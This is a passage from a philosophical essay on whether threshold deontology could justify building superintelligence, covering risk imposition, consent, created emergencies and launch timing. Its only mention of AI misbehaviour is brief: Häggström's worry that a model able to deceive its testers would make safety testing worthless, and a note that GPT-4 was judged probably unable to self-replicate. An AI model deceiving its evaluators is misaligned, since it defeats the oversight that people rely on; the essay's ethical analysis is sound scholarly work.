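Johnson considers two ways of grounding a threshold. The first bases constraints on human dignity and their limits on human welfare. Johnson distrusts this because it seems to let enough welfare outweigh anyone's dignity. If the two were on a par, people should also feel something like tragic remorse whenever they respected a constraint at the expense of welfare. But someone who refuses to murder one person to save two others may be sad about the two deaths without having reason to feel responsible for them. Johnson therefore takes the second way, which bases both the constraint and its limit on dignity.

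Johnson borrows two terms that help explain how dignity could play both roles. F. M. Kamm calls people inviolable to the extent that there are circumstances in which others may not harm them. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen calls people unignorable to the extent that there are circumstances in which others may not allow them to be harmed. Absolutists about killing make everyone as inviolable as possible, but then nobody is unignorable if the only way to save them is to kill. Consequentialists make people hard to ignore but easy to violate. A threshold gives everyone some of each protection, which gives deontologists a good reason to want one. But this reason, like Johnson's argument about Janik, does not settle where the threshold lies.

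### Lines in other theories

Threshold deontologists can also point out that their absolutist critics face a similar problem. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that when there is only some chance that a constraint applies, absolutist theories are in danger of becoming absurdly demanding or irrelevant to real decisions. For example, a ban on every act with any chance of killing an innocent person would rule out driving, while a ban only on acts that are certain to kill one would hardly ever apply. An absolutist who wants to avoid both results has to set a probability threshold, and can then be asked why it is 1% rather than 0.9%.

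*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* (2025) concerns a parallel problem about which beings matter morally. On a widely held view, a being has moral status if it has enough of some relevant property, which again implies a threshold.

Ellis's solution to the problem of arbitrariness is to model moral requirements on the law. Lawmakers often have to choose an arbitrary point, but the range they choose from is not arbitrary, because it roughly follows from the law's purpose. Ellis thinks morality could work the same way if we gave up the idea that some acts are wrong in themselves. Most deontologists would regard that as giving up deontology. They can still reply that arbitrariness is a poor reason for switching to absolutism, since absolutists also have a boundary they can't fully explain, although this reply doesn't solve the problem.

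### Creating the emergency

A threshold also gives people a reason to change how many lives are at stake. Alexander illustrates this with a case that Cook quotes. Suppose that torturing an innocent person is permissible only if it saves at least 100 lives. A terrorist has hidden a bomb and 99 hostages, and he would reveal where they are if the police tortured his innocent mother. Ninety-nine lives are too few to permit this, so the police trick a man in a wheelchair, who was far enough from the bomb to survive, into moving so close that he could not get away in time. Now that 100 lives are at stake, they torture the mother, the terrorist gives in, and everyone survives.

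The case is awkward for threshold deontologists because the man seems no worse off and has even avoided a risk of injury. If the police had explained their plan, he might have gone willingly. But deontologists can hardly let volunteers reduce the mother's protection by walking into danger, so the police could make their act permissible only by deceiving him.

Cook replies that tricking the man was wrong because the police used him as a means to torturing somebody else. And although the torture saved 100 people, the trick saved only the 99 hostages and spared the man a possible injury. Saving a million lives might have justified both acts. Cook is right about the trick, but this doesn't help the mother. Cook still accepts that the police could permissibly torture her once the man was in place, so she loses her protection because the police have wronged someone else.

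It seems better to assess the trick and the torture as one plan. If the police do nothing, 99 people die. If they carry out the plan, nobody dies but the mother is tortured. The plan saves 99 lives, one short of the threshold, so it is wrong. The man's life does not count in its favour, because only the plan put him in danger. Comparing the plan with what would have happened without it gives this result without a special rule against creating emergencies.

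The case becomes harder if the police repent after moving the man, who now cannot escape. Torture really would then save 100 lives. A strict rule that people may never appeal to an emergency they created would leave the man to die because of what the police did to him. Without such a rule, the police could benefit from their own wrongdoing. Even the strict rule would allow torture if one officer moved the man and a colleague who knew nothing about it had to decide whether to torture the mother, because the colleague created no emergency. A cynical police force could exploit this by assigning the two acts to different officers.

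A reasonable compromise would apply the original comparison to people who created the danger in order to justify what they did next, and to anyone working with them. Everyone else could count all the lives now at risk. This is hard on the man in the wheelchair if only the officers who tricked him could save him. It is also odd that if he had wheeled himself towards the bomb by chance, his arrival would make the torture permissible. The mother could fairly ask why a stranger's movements should matter so much to her. This is the arbitrariness problem again, but it is less severe if the threshold is vague, because one more life would then make only a slight difference.

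Deontologists faced this type of manoeuvre before anyone proposed thresholds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that narrowing deontological duties, for instance to cover only what a person causes and not what they allow, invites the evasion that Leo Katz calls "avoision".

### Whether AI developers create their own justification

The main benefits in the override argument do not depend on a manufactured emergency, because people would be dying of ageing and disease even if no company had ever tried to build superintelligence.

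The charge has more force when a company claims that it must build superintelligence because otherwise a less careful rival will. The right comparison is with what would have happened if the company had stayed out of the race. It can fairly count protecting people from its rivals as a benefit if they would have raced anyway, but it cannot use that protection to justify having entered if its own success drew them in. Each company may say truthfully that it did not create the race alone, but this is like the police force that divides up the work. Judged together, the companies created much of the emergency and could do a great deal to end it.

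A closer parallel to the man in the wheelchair would be a company that released a model useful to attackers and then argued that it had to build a more powerful one to defend against them. The new model would protect people who are in danger only because of the old one. Their safety could still be a good reason to build the new model, since they should not have to suffer for the company's mistake. But the company could not cite their safety to justify the whole course of action.

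Few developers, if any, started a race to have an excuse for continuing it, so most are not guilty of what the police did. But those who helped start it have a stronger duty than outsiders to look for a milder way out, such as an agreement to slow down.

### Stopping partway and choosing victims

In another of Alexander's cases, a terrorist has hidden 100 hostages in several places with a bomb at each. The police begin torturing his mother on live television. He tells them where to find one hostage. With only 99 still in danger, the threshold is no longer met, so the police have to stop. Alexander concludes that the police have in effect tortured her to save one person, and that the other hostages served only to meet the threshold.

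Cook thinks the police should carry on, because the 100 lives that the torture will save in total justify it from start to finish. On this view, if the terrorist was going to reveal only 50 hostages, the torture was never permissible. This avoids the absurd result that the police must stop partway through, but it allows past rescues to count in favour of more torture. With one hostage left, the police could keep torturing the mother to save a single life, although saving one life could never have justified starting.

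A sliding scale is another answer. Suppose that the torture would last ten hours and free one hostage every six minutes. After the first release, 99 people are still in danger, but less torture remains. If the number of lives needed falls in proportion to the remaining torture, the police can continue to the end without counting the people they have already saved. But six minutes of torture would then be permissible to save one life, which many deontologists would deny. The question also matters for AI because a company builds its systems in stages. It could try to justify each new stage by the benefits still to come, or by those of the whole project.

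Alexander also imagines that the police hold the terrorist's innocent brother and sister, and torture both because they are not sure that torturing one would be enough. The 100 lives at stake can justify torturing only one person, so the police have acted wrongly, but it is unclear which sibling they have wronged. Cook answers that the moral harm is impersonal and belongs to neither sibling. This gives up an advantage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to deontology, its ability to explain why particular people are entitled to complain. It seems more natural to say that the police wronged both. They needed to justify a plan to torture two people, and they could not justify it to either of them.

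### Whether threshold deontology is really consequentialism

The encyclopedia also mentions a worry that threshold deontology collapses into consequentialism. Citing Amartya Sen, it suggests that the sliding-scale version may always give the same verdicts as a form of consequentialism that puts extra weight on the agent's own acts.

This is easy to show for the simple multiplier. Suppose an agent counts each death she causes as equal to k deaths she fails to prevent. Killing C people scores −k·C, and letting B people die scores −B. Killing therefore scores better exactly when B is greater than k·C, which is also when the multiplier function makes it permissible.

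But to match the deontologist's verdicts, the formula must give extra weight only to what the agent does now. If a killing were a thousand times as bad as any other death, whoever committed it, a person ought to kill one innocent to stop a murderer from killing two, since −1,000 is better than −2,000. Constraints forbid this, so the weight must apply only to the agent's own killings. It also must not apply to deaths caused by the agent's past actions. Thomson's careless surgeon has already given five patients a harmful drug, and will have killed them unless the operation goes ahead. If each of the surgeon's own killings counts as a thousand deaths, operating, which kills one person, scores −1,000 and refusing scores −5,000. The surgeon then ought to operate, which the deontologist denies.

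So a consequentialist can copy the verdicts, but only by choosing the weights to fit them. Even then, the weighted view requires killing as soon as that has the better score, while many threshold deontologists would only permit it. A weighted total also does not by itself explain why the agent would owe anything special to the victim. Where the two theories do agree, that need not count against either. Portmore, in *Deontology Is Compatible with Act-Consequentialism*, objects to the textbook assumption that deontology and consequentialism exclude each other. The override argument requires only that constraints hold against small gains and yield to large enough ones, whatever the theory is called.

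Saul Smilansky objects that threshold deontologists are not deontologists at all. Suppose terrorists will destroy a major city unless the authorities punish an innocent person. Smilansky allows that punishing the person might be the right decision, but denies that anyone could make it as a deontologist. In his view, people who let constraints prevail in some cases and consequences in others have a "half-and-half" position and should call themselves pluralists.

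Cook replies that the halves are very unequal. If it takes fifty lives to justify one murder, a figure Nagel used as an example, the weights are more like 50 to 1, and threshold deontologists will agree with absolutists in almost every decision. Cook also thinks that breaking a constraint is always wrong to some extent, even when it is justified, whereas allowing bad consequences is wrong only once they reach the threshold. If someone refuses to torture one innocent person to prevent the torture of another, it would be natural for them to tell the victim afterwards "I'm sorry he did that to you", but not "I'm sorry I allowed that". Cook concedes that a view with low thresholds might deserve to be called pluralist.

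Much of this dispute is about terminology. But Cook's point about frequency assumes that catastrophes seldom depend on one person's choice. If powerful technology regularly put millions of lives at stake, thresholds would regularly be passed, and threshold deontologists would often decide the most important questions by consequences.

### Cases far from the threshold

A threshold deontologist who cannot say exactly where the threshold is can still be confident about cases far from it. Whether it takes fifty lives, a thousand or a million to justify killing one person, a surgeon may not kill a patient to save five, and someone may kill one person if nothing else will save eight billion. The deontologist can be equally confident when the wrong is small and the disaster is otherwise certain. No plausible threshold would forbid a lie that was the only way to prevent human extinction.

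Large numbers do not make the override argument secure in the same way, because there are billions of people on both sides. Suppose a project would certainly kill a tenth of the eight billion people alive and save the rest from dying of old age. It would kill 800 million and save 7.2 billion, or nine for each person killed. Multipliers of fifty and a thousand would both forbid this, so we would not need to know which was correct. But a threshold that only adds 999 to the number of deaths would easily permit it. So would the standard that most people apply to diverting a trolley, where saving five is enough to justify one death.

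A further question is whether a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone is morally like the certain killing of one person in ten. Even setting that aside, whether the project is permissible depends less on the exact number than on the form of the threshold, and on whether endangering people in this way is more like diverting a trolley or cutting up the surgeon's healthy patient.

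## Whether risking everyone's life breaks a constraint

AI developers don't intend to kill anyone, and if their systems turn out well, they won't have killed anyone either. So the constraint that forbids a surgeon from killing a healthy patient doesn't obviously apply to them. Premise 1 of the override argument depends on a constraint that people can break just by putting others in danger.

There seems to be a moral constraint against exposing other people to a risk of death. Suppose a man creeps into a stranger's bedroom, points a revolver with one loaded chamber at her head and pulls the trigger for fun. The gun doesn't fire, and she sleeps on and never finds out. He seems to have wronged her seriously without injuring her. Yet every driver imposes some risk of death on strangers, and few people think that driving to the shops wrongs anybody. A good account of the constraint has to explain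 both judgements.

### Harm, risk and kinds of act

On the simplest account, people have a right only against actual harm. This implies that a driver who gets home without an accident has violated nobody's rights, which seems correct, but it implies the same about the man with the revolver. We could still say that he has a vicious character, but the sleeping woman would have no complaint of her own about the risk.

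This account is also little use to anyone deciding what to do. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, imagines an engineer who must decide whether to reinforce a bridge before one very heavy load crosses it. Without the work, there is a 50% chance the bridge will collapse. She doesn't reinforce it, and it holds. If only the actual outcome matters, she did the right thing. Hansson uses the case against a version of utilitarianism, but it raises the same problem for the view that people have a right only against harm. On that view, AI developers would learn whether they had violated anyone's rights only when it was too late to stop.

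A second account gives people a right not to be exposed to risk by others. This right faces the dilemma that Huemer raised for absolutists, since it must either rule out driving or apply only above some minimum probability. Nozick asked how small the probability of a harm could be and still violate someone's rights, and pointed out that on traditional theories, stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights. Because these theories set no minimum size for a harm, they have no obvious reason to set a minimum probability for a risk. Hansson concludes that any such limit would have to come from outside the theory.

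Hansson himself proposes that people have a right not to be exposed to risk, but that other considerations can override it. He doesn't think it is enough for the total benefits to exceed the total risks, because a factory could then endanger its neighbours for the sake of customers elsewhere. Requiring every risk to benefit the person who bears it would be too strict, since a pedestrian gains nothing from a particular stranger's car journey. But she may well gain from living in a society where everyone, including her, may drive. Hansson extends this idea to whole systems in which people exchange different risks and benefits. He also requires the system to be fair, since otherwise a privileged class could leave all the dangerous work to people who were barely better off than they would be outside society. His final rule allows people to expose someone to a risk only as part of an equitable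 social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage.

Infringing a right of this kind can be permissible even when it doesn't avert a catastrophe. Someone who accepts Hansson's rule could agree that building superintelligence infringes people's rights but deny that the benefits must be anywhere near the threshold that would justify killing.

A third account concerns how the wrong of risking a death relates to the wrong of causing one. Many theorists assume that the wrong shrinks in proportion to the probability of death. If killing one person is permissible only when it saves more than 1,000, then a 1% chance of killing one person would be permissible only when it saves more than ten. Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, calls this view the multiplicative model and argues that it belongs to consequentialism. Consequentialists want to bring about as much good as possible,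 so it makes sense for them to weight each outcome by its probability. But deontologists who forbid lying because it is disrespectful are not trying to minimise the total amount of disrespect, so their theory does not imply that a one-in-ten risk of lying is a tenth as disrespectful as telling a lie.

Tenenbaum thinks instead that a change in risk can change what kind of act someone performs. Killing a person is one kind of act, seriously endangering them is another, and doing something that isn't guaranteed to be safe is a third. These kinds don't correspond neatly to probabilities. In his example, Tenenbaum is such a bad shot that a man would be more likely to die as a passenger in his car than if he fired at the man a few times from ten metres away. Firing at the man would still count as endangering him, and giving him a lift would not. We can also see that it is wrong to hold a baby out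 of a high window for fresh air but can be fine to take a child white-water rafting, without knowing which is riskier.

Tenenbaum gives the example of a theory with three rules: nobody may kill, nobody may endanger a life except to secure a very significant good, and people may impose trivial risks to secure small goods. The second rule might allow a high-speed car chase to stop a murderer, but not one to make another driver apologise.

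Building a system with, say, a 5% chance of killing everyone would fall under the second rule if anything does. Premise 1 would then be true, but the rule contains an exception, and a cure for every disease is surely a very significant good. But the exception can't be unlimited. In another of Tenenbaum's cases, a driver is taking food to a town suffering from famine. The quick route crosses farmland where children play, and he wouldn't be able to see them from his truck. Tenenbaum thinks the driver should take this route at harvest time, when a strict rule keeps the children away, but may not take it during the school holidays, even though the food might otherwise arrive too late.

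This account's weakness is that it gives little help in deciding how significant the good must be. A developer who reduced the risk of extinction from 20% to 2% would still be endangering everyone, but her actions would be much easier to justify. Tenenbaum can accept this, since he agrees that the level of risk matters and denies only that multiplication explains why.

On either of the last two accounts, imposing a substantial risk of death needs a special justification. Developers can deny this only on the first account, which also implies that the man with the revolver breaks no constraint.

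### Decker's comparison with driving

In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blogger Nicholas Decker argues that a deontologist could hardly oppose AI development without hypocrisy. Developing AI only makes it possible that people will die, and we all do things that raise other people's risk of death, such as driving to work or talking to someone who might catch flu from us. Decker concludes that risking deaths can't be wrong in itself. He also thinks that once deontologists argue about which numbers to believe, they have "acceded to consequentialism".

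He is right that a ban on all risks would be absurd, but someone can use probabilities without being a consequentialist. Hansson describes a gas leak in a chemical factory. Sending in the only qualified repairman would give him a 90% chance of dying. Releasing the gas would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying, so we should expect about ten deaths instead of roughly one. Hansson thinks that a rational person could still refuse to send in the repairman, because it would be unfair to him. That person would be paying attention to the probabilities without trying to minimise expected deaths.

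Driving also differs from building superintelligence in ways that matter to a deontologist, most plainly in the size of the risk. Hansson reports that the most common proposals for a level below which a risk of death is of no concern are one in 100,000 and one in a million, and that proposals above one in 10,000 are hard to find. A 1% chance of extinction is a thousand times higher than one in 100,000, and Dario Amodei's estimate is at least 10%. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a billion could reasonably compare AI to driving, but then the dispute is about how large the risk is, and deontologists need not be hypocrites.

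The risk from AI is also less reciprocal than the risk from driving. Motorists impose similar risks on one another, whereas a few companies are imposing the risk from AI on billions of people who can't do anything comparable in return. The fact that the developers could die too doesn't by itself justify imposing the risk, since drunk drivers also share the danger they create. Under Hansson's rule, developers would have to show that the arrangement benefits each person and shares the advantages fairly. This may be possible if superintelligence cures everyone, but it would be much harder if only the rich could afford the cure.

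Precautions are another difference. Governments license drivers, set speed limits and change the rules after accidents, but nobody could learn from an accident that killed everyone. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) compares the release of GPT-4 in 2023 with the first nuclear test. Neither led to disaster, but both went ahead while the projects' own experts were asking for more research. Before the nuclear test, three Manhattan Project physicists investigated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They concluded that this was very unlikely but called further work "highly desirable". In a report published with GPT-4, OpenAI judged that the model probably could not yet replicate itself and gather resources, but said that more research was needed.

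Developers can fairly reply that they test their products far more than any motorist tests a car. Häggström doubts that this is enough, because testing cannot cover every situation a model will encounter, and because the results are worthless if the model is able and inclined to deceive its testers. Whether a precaution is adequate also depends on the alternatives. Tenenbaum mentions two life-saving pills, one with bad side effects in one case in a million and the other in two cases in a million. Both risks are tiny, but giving a patient the second pill might be wrong simply because the first is available. Similarly, a developer who could make a system safer by waiting a few months would need a good reason not to wait.

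Finally, deaths on the road mostly happen a few at a time, whereas an AI catastrophe could kill everyone together. This doesn't obviously make the risk worse for any one person, and in one respect it counts in favour of AI. If eight billion people each faced an independent 1% risk of death, about 80 million would almost certainly die, but with a single 1% risk of extinction there is a 99% chance that nobody would.

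Another of Tenenbaum's examples shows why that might matter. If he drives to a shop, his car will release a virus that spreads across the world and kills the one person who is not immune at that moment. Each person's chance of being the victim is about one in seven billion, far lower than the risks people accept from traffic. But someone is almost certain to die, and Tenenbaum thinks the trip is clearly wrong. He uses the case against Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch, who argue that a risky act can be permissible if, for each person considered separately, the agent is morally certain of not wronging them.

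On the other hand, when someone dies in a road accident, their children, their friends and everything else they cared about usually survive, whereas extinction would leave nothing. Extinction also undermines the usual argument for choosing the option with the best average result, which is that good and bad luck balance out over many decisions. As Hansson points out, an event like nuclear war is too large for anything to balance it. A deontologist who drives to work can therefore consistently object to AI development, even before considering whether anyone has agreed to the risk.

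### Whose consent developers would need

People can waive their rights. If everyone on Earth freely agreed to the risk, nobody could complain that developers had imposed it, and premise 1 would be false.

Häggström asks readers to imagine being in a taxi with their two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to open. The driver suggests jumping the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. A sane passenger would refuse. Häggström observes that the driver at least asked, whereas Sam Altman, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5, had asked few or none of the people whose lives he might be risking.

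Häggström mentions two other differences. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk from AI, and the possible gains and losses are both vastly greater. He thinks all of these differences give Altman even more reason for restraint than the taxi driver has. That seems doubtful for the gains, because a passenger having a heart attack on the way to hospital might well want the driver to jump.

Häggström does not think that every person must agree, because hardly any large engineering project could go ahead if everyone affected had a veto. Hansson makes the same point about everyday life. If we all had vetoes, I could stop you from heating your house with coal and you could stop me from driving, "creating a society of stalemates". But Hansson also thinks that anything less than a veto shouldn't be called informed consent, because individuals can't opt out.

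Häggström therefore thinks developers would need collective consent, given democratically through elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed about it. He defends this partly by arguing that superintelligence would transform work and society even if it killed nobody. In *Full speed ahead!*, a later reply to Bostrom, he sets the minimum at a solid majority of the world's population.

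It isn't clear that a majority can consent on everyone's behalf, as Häggström needs. The surgeon's five dying patients can't authorise the operation by outvoting the healthy young man. If consent works by waiving a right, people can only waive their own. A vote could still matter, because a fair common procedure may be the best way to decide when people can't take or refuse a risk separately. A government that approved the project after such a vote would have much more authority than a company that consulted nobody. But the voters in one country have no obvious authority to endanger people in another, and the outvoted minority would still face a risk they had refused. Democratic approval therefore looks more like a reason for overriding the minority's right than like consent on their behalf.

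### What people have said so far

In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer people who want to hurry AI development for the sake of the sick and dying. They write that, as far as they know, nobody has asked those patients whether they want to put their families and countrymen in severe danger for the chance of a cure, and nobody has asked the families and countrymen either. These are separate objections. A dying woman might refuse a cure that endangered her grandchildren, in which case developers couldn't claim to act on her behalf. Even if she wanted to take the chance, she couldn't consent to it on her grandchildren's behalf.

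Some people have clearly refused to accept this risk. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). In their complaint, they object that no other industry may treat the development of unsafe products as inevitable, "much less ones that could kill us all".

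The legal grounds are narrower than the right against risk that this seems to invoke. The plaintiffs rely on a California law against unfair competition. They allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with the use of property such as computer systems, and that this has forced the plaintiffs to divert resources from other work. The rest of the title of Public Citizen's announcement, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), mentions bioweapons and cyberattacks but not extinction. The judge could therefore grant or refuse the plaintiffs' request without deciding whether developers may expose everyone to a risk of death.

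It is harder to know how many people share the plaintiffs' view, and Decker and Häggström can only offer guesses. Decker believes that everyone now alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality. Häggström thinks the average person would not accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Public Citizen has published an article with the headline "Huge Majorities Want AI Stopped Immediately". Even if that is true, it doesn't show that Häggström is right, since people may want to stop AI because they fear for their jobs, and may not have considered that it could extend their lives.

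A poll on the actual choice would have to specify the risk of extinction, the benefit and the effect of waiting, and survey people in many countries. The answers would show whether developers could expect to get consent if they asked for it, but they would not be consent, because telling a pollster that a gamble sounds worthwhile does not authorise a company to take it.

### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

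The best reply to these objections is that the people in danger are also the people who stand to gain. Bostrom makes this point with a comparison to surgery. A patient with advanced heart disease can expect to live only several more months without a bypass. The operation might kill him at once, but if it succeeds he will have many more years in better health.

In the cases that make constraints so compelling, an agent harms or endangers some people for the sake of others. The transplant surgeon kills one person to benefit others, and Tenenbaum's driver would endanger children for the sake of people in another town. Bostrom's surgeon, by contrast, endangers the patient for the patient's own sake. If superintelligence would give everyone a much longer life, developers can deny that they are treating anybody as a resource for others.

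But surgeons need consent too. If a competent patient refuses a bypass, the surgeon may not perform it, even if refusing is foolish. Doctors may sometimes operate on an unconscious patient because they can't ask him and can reasonably assume that he would agree, but most people can be asked about AI. Häggström complains that Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent. In his defence, Bostrom denies that his analysis implies any particular policy by itself, but anyone who uses his comparison to show that developers may go ahead has to explain why they don't need people's consent.

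One explanation is that nobody can have this operation alone. Suppose everyone in a hospital ward has the same fatal disease. Some patients will die within days and others have decades left. The only treatment is a gas that the doctor must release through the ventilation system. It will probably cure everyone but might kill everyone, and nobody can leave. If a single patient can veto the treatment, others will die because of that patient's caution. Requiring unanimous consent seems much less reasonable here than in an ordinary hospital.

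Still, a patient who refuses the gas is refusing to let the doctor endanger him, not killing the others. The healthy young man in the surgeon's case is entitled to keep his organs, even though his refusal also leaves five people to die. The doctor on the ward has a better argument than the transplant surgeon, because the gas would probably save the man who refuses it. The question is whether that benefit can justify releasing the gas without his agreement.

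### Whether expected benefit can replace consent

Contractualists hold that an act is wrong if nobody could justify it by principles that everyone would have reason to accept. They disagree about how to apply this to risk. Ex ante contractualists look at each person's prospects before the outcome is known, and ex post contractualists look at what actually happens to each person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* explains why both views have some appeal. People often accept a small risk of death for a minor benefit, such as when they cycle to the shops to save half an hour, so it seems reasonable for them to accept a rule that lets others impose similar risks on them. But if everyone follows this rule, a few people will die so that many others can save a little time, and that is hard to justify to those who die.

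The philosopher Johann Frick is a prominent defender of the ex ante approach, which is more useful to AI developers. If building superintelligence would improve everyone's prospects, no individual seems to have a reason to reject it in advance. The usual ex post objection is also weaker here than it is for traffic, because extinction would not sacrifice a few people for the convenience of the rest. But an ex post contractualist could reply that if the gamble failed, everyone would suffer a terrible loss and nobody would have gained anything that could justify it.

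Wonnell asks more directly whether constraints should yield when everyone would expect to benefit from suspending them. He reports the legal scholar Matthew Adler's objection that expecting to gain from an arrangement is not the same as choosing it, so the arrangement lacks the authority of consent. Adler adds that it may also turn out badly for a particular person. Wonnell answers that it makes sense to apply moral standards to decisions that make the best use of imperfect information. This is a good answer to the point about bad outcomes but not to the one about consent, since a patient's refusal still counts even when the surgeon has calculated the odds correctly.

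Wonnell himself sees a danger in letting officials break constraints because people would supposedly have waived them at some earlier stage. He suggests this fear may be one reason people call some rights inalienable. The argument is even more worrying when a company makes it, since the company profits from taking the risk and controls much of the evidence about how large the risk is.

A further problem arises when a plan takes several steps. Kowalczyk's *People in Suitcases* discusses "ex-ante deontology", which tries to combine constraints with the idea that one should act in everyone's interest where possible. Suppose a surgeon has six unconscious patients. Five need organs and one is healthy, but the surgeon doesn't yet know which one is healthy. Killing the healthy patient to save the others would raise each patient's chance of survival from one in six to five in six, so the plan is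 in everyone's interest. But to carry it out, the surgeon has to find out who is healthy, and the operation is then against that person's interest. The surgeon must either abandon a plan that was best for everyone or kill someone who will gain nothing from it.

Kowalczyk argues that problems with decisions over time mean we must choose between ordinary deontology and a more consequentialist morality, and recommends the second. But a deontologist can choose the first and conclude that the operation's being in everyone's expected interest is not enough to make it permissible.

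Building superintelligence would also take many decisions, and people's prospects could change between them. Developers might learn from tests that a system was more dangerous than they had thought. Or doctors might find effective treatments for ageing without superintelligence, and Bostrom says the best time to launch could then be much later. Even if a company could once truthfully say that everyone would benefit from its project, it would have to check at each stage whether this was still true.

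It is also unclear what counts as a benefit to someone who dislikes risk. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them immediately, and that many might refuse even if they were also given $10,000. The flip doesn't lower their life expectancy, so they evidently care about more than the average result. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that people deciding for others should use the others' attitudes to risk. Luc Bovens thinks it is reasonable to be more cautious on someone's behalf than they would be themselves. Bostrom allows for some caution in his models, and going ahead still often comes out better. But a developer who only maximised everyone's life expectancy could be taking a gamble that many people would reasonably refuse.

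### Conflicts over timing

Even if superintelligence would make everyone better off, some people might be better off if it came later. Bostrom finds that old, sick, poor or miserable people should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they are likely to die sooner or have less to lose. Young, healthy and comfortable people can wait until it is safer. He adds that people's stated preferences may differ from their self-interest. For instance, a grandmother may care more about her grandchild's safety than about her own survival.

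The conflict could be sharp, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that launching superintelligence today has a 20% chance of killing everyone, that ten more years of safety research would reduce this to 10%, and that a successful launch would give everyone still alive a very long life. Suppose also that an 85-year-old woman has a 30% chance of surviving another ten years, and a 20-year-old man has a 99% chance. If developers launch now, each has an 80% chance of a very long life. If developers wait, her chance falls to 27% and his rises to about 89%.

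Both might prefer launching now to never launching. But developers could also wait, and launching now gives the young man worse prospects than waiting would. He therefore has a reason to reject an immediate launch even on the ex ante view, and the old woman has a reason to reject a delay. Neither date is best for everyone, so developers can't defend their choice by saying that each person would have agreed to it.

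An ex ante contractualist might decide between them by asking who has more to lose. The woman would lose 53 percentage points from waiting, and the man would lose only nine from an immediate launch, so this method favours launching now. Bostrom similarly thinks that giving more weight to benefits for worse-off people would probably justify an earlier launch.

For a deontologist, however, the two complaints differ in kind, because the woman can complain that other people failed to save her, while the man can complain that they endangered him. The constraint makes his complaint harder to override, so comparing 53 with nine isn't enough to settle the matter. If there were enough people in the woman's position, their lives might still justify imposing the extra risk on him. But that would be a reason to override his right, which assumes that he has one, as premise 1 claims.

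## Which benefits can count towards a threshold

Even if the 20-year-old man in that example has a right not to be endangered, a large enough benefit to other people might override it. But the cases philosophers use to explain thresholds, such as Janik's, nearly always involve preventing something terrible. Nobody in these cases kills to make other people richer or to help them live to 200. Premise 3 of the override argument therefore needs a reason to treat providing the benefits of superintelligence like stopping a bomb.

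### Whether missing a benefit can be a disaster

One answer is that missing a great benefit is itself a great harm. Thomson (1990), in *The Realm of Rights*, uses "good for a person" and "bad for a person" in this way. Stopping a piano from falling on someone is good for that person, and failing to get food is bad for a starving person. Thomson compares this to the economist's idea of opportunity cost, and adds that an event can be bad for people who never find out about it. On this view, if superintelligence could have given you a thousand healthy years and nobody built it, something very bad would have happened to you, even if you never knew.

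This way of talking is consistent, but it can't show that missing a benefit is bad enough to justify breaking a constraint. Suppose one 30-year-old woman will die tonight unless she gets a drug that would let her live to 70. Another 30-year-old woman is healthy and will live to 70 anyway, but a different drug would let her live to 110. Each drug adds forty years, yet most people would think it more urgent to treat the dying woman.

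A principle proposed by Voorhoeve (2014) in *How should we aggregate competing claims?* helps to explain this. As Tomlin (2017) sets it out in *On Limited Aggregation*, a person's claim to help is stronger the more she would gain and the worse off she would be without help. The dying woman has the stronger claim because she would otherwise get only thirty years of life. On this account, no sharp line separates averting a harm from conferring a benefit. Curing a fatal childhood disease closely resembles stopping a bomb, giving someone a second holiday home does not resemble it at all, and extending the lives of people who would already reach old age falls somewhere in between.

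### Deaths from ageing and disease

Bostrom answers the slogan that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence by pointing out that everyone will also die if nobody builds it. He cites 170,000 deaths a day from ageing, disease and other misfortunes. That is about a million every six days, as many as the hidden nuclear device would kill. If a new virus were killing people at this rate, everyone would call it a catastrophe. It's hard to see why the deaths should matter less because people have always died in these ways.

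It also does not seem to matter that villains are responsible for bombs but not for cancer. Thomson imagines two communities, one starving because of villains and the other because of nature, and says that food would be equally good for both. By the same reasoning, a patient gains as much from a cure as a bomb's intended victim does from a rescue.

The usual objection is that developers who decided not to build superintelligence would be failing to save these patients, not killing them. Thomson goes further and argues that people don't have a claim to be saved. Suppose that Alfred, one of the transplant surgeon's patients, did have such a claim. Death would be as bad for Alfred as for the healthy young man, so on her account their claims would be equally strong. The surgeon would then be allowed to toss a coin to decide whether to kill the young man for his heart, but doing so would obviously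 be wrong.

But this objection applies to the bomb as well as to ageing. If Janik left the bomb alone, he would not be killing the 10,001 people either, but failing to save them from someone else's crime. The difference between killing and letting die explains why there is a constraint and why it takes so many lives to override it, but it is no reason to leave deaths from disease out of the count. Thomson herself thinks that saving people can justify infringing a claim even though the people saved had no claim to be saved.

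A more serious worry is that ageing, unlike a bomb threat, never ends. If 170,000 deaths a day amount to a catastrophe, humanity has always been in one, and it may always be possible to meet the threshold for breaking constraints. Suppose that medical researchers could cure Alzheimer's disease only by killing ten unwilling people in an experiment. Many threshold deontologists would be appalled if they went ahead, but a multiplier of 1,000 would permit it if the cure saved more than 10,000 lives, which it easily would.

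They could avoid this result by limiting thresholds to sudden emergencies, but they would then have to explain why the victims of a flood count for more than the victims of a slow disease. Or they could say that a catastrophe has to destroy a society, whereas families and cities survive the deaths of their oldest members. But then a bomb that killed 10,001 people in a large country would not be a catastrophe either. It seems more consistent to accept that the experiment would be permissible under the conditions described, and to add that researchers are almost never in those conditions, because they rarely know that an experiment will work and even more rarely know that nothing milder would. Developers who appeal to deaths from ageing have to meet the same two conditions.

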